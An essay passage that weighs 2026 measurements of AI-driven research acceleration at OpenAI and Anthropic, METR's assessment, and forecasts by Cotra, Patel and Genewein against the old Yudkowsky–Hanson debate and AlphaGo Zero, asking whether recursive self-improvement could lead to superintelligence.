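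Perfect play limits skill at Go, although nobody knows how close today's programs are to it. Nobody has identified a similar limit for intelligence in general. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. That standard is very high but not obviously impossible to meet. They add that such a system wouldn't be omnipotent and might, for example, still fail to cure ageing. The more immediate limits are the supply of chips and electricity and the time that real experiments take.

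Go therefore had a much better reward signal than AI research has, and its experiments took far fewer resources. Both are reasons to expect AI research to progress more slowly. But Go's training loop lacked the feature that could make AI research speed up, and Go may also have a lower ceiling on performance. AlphaGo Zero's learning curve can't show which of these differences matters most.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

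Until recently this argument had almost no direct evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

A second report, published in November as *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, found that in October the agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The results varied by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the complex code that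 runs finished models.

OpenAI acknowledged that AI doesn't necessarily improve at the same rate as agents complete more tasks. If agents do half of a project instantly and the other half takes as long as before, the project goes only twice as fast. One also has to measure the models' progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen interviews. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

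The estimate depends heavily on choices in the analysis. Reasonable alternatives give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that attribution. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

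METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which makes the finding weaker evidence for fast progress. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

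Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculated how much labour the doubling would require. A model's capability depends on its training computation and the quality of its algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. By the square-root formula, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that it would now take about ten times as much. Anthropic staff informally estimated about twelve, but they were judging their own productivity, which people often do badly.

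Forecasters had again expected slower progress. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. This miss and the one for Go don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI progress, since people mostly remember the surprises.

### From a doubling to superintelligence

Cotra observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

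AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel thinks this matters less for AI research, because mathematicians want understanding while AI companies mainly want a method that works, and persistently testing combinations of known ideas can find one. He reports an AI researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because its ingredients were already available.

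Patel's forecast depends on a narrow ability, AI research, producing a broad one. He grants that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that a system that can solve a famous problem still can't edit his videos. He expects systems that are very good at AI research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, and the resulting models to be much more general. An AI that improves a learning method might make every later model better, whereas getting better at Go didn't make AlphaGo better at anything else. This difference is the best reason to think that the Go comparison understates what could happen.

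The step could still fail. A study that Patel commissioned compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. He takes this as good news for automation, because most of the gain came from methods for filtering and synthesizing text, which AI researchers can develop without expertise in other subjects. But the finding applies only to pretraining. For skills such as running a hospital ward, useful data may have to come from people and places that no AI company controls.

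*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists recursive self-improvement as only one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger models trained on more data, new technical paradigms, and better coordination among many AI agents, and the routes can combine. The paper estimates that each year hardware gets 1.5 times cheaper, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times more efficient. Together, these multiply effective computation by about 11 each year, or, rounding down to 10, by ten billion in a decade. Nobody knows whether capability would grow in proportion to computation or only by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase. AI could therefore pass people by a wide margin without an intelligence explosion, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

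### Which claims from 2017 this affects

Language models are much better evidence than AlphaGo for Yudkowsky's claim that AI can gain ability quickly before it improves itself. They became useful across a wide range of subjects while people were still doing nearly all AI research. Hanson estimated in the same exchange that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries. That estimate now looks far too long, although he was right that a single game couldn't refute it.

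The evidence is mixed on whether broad ability needs many separate tools. One network handles mathematics, code and conversation, which counts against Hanson. But Patel's finding about data fits Hanson's view that most progress comes from a lot of detailed practical work.

METR's assessment bears more directly on Yudkowsky's older claim about self-improvement, which AlphaGo Zero could not test. If AI is responsible for most of the speed-up, then *s* is above 1 and part of the loop exists. This is not enough to show an explosion, because *h* may be just as large. Repeating the measurement in late 2027 would help settle the question. Progress at four times the old rate, without a matching increase in computing power, would suggest that the gains compound. If the rate were still only double, that would suggest harder problems were offsetting the extra research.

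None of this settles Hanson's main question, whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI is speeding up their research, but if it speeds up every leading company by a similar amount, none gains a lead over the others. DeepMind's lead at Go lasted only until others had copied its published method. A company that kept its methods secret and used its best models only for its own research might keep a lead longer, but neither AlphaGo nor the 2026 measurements show how much longer.
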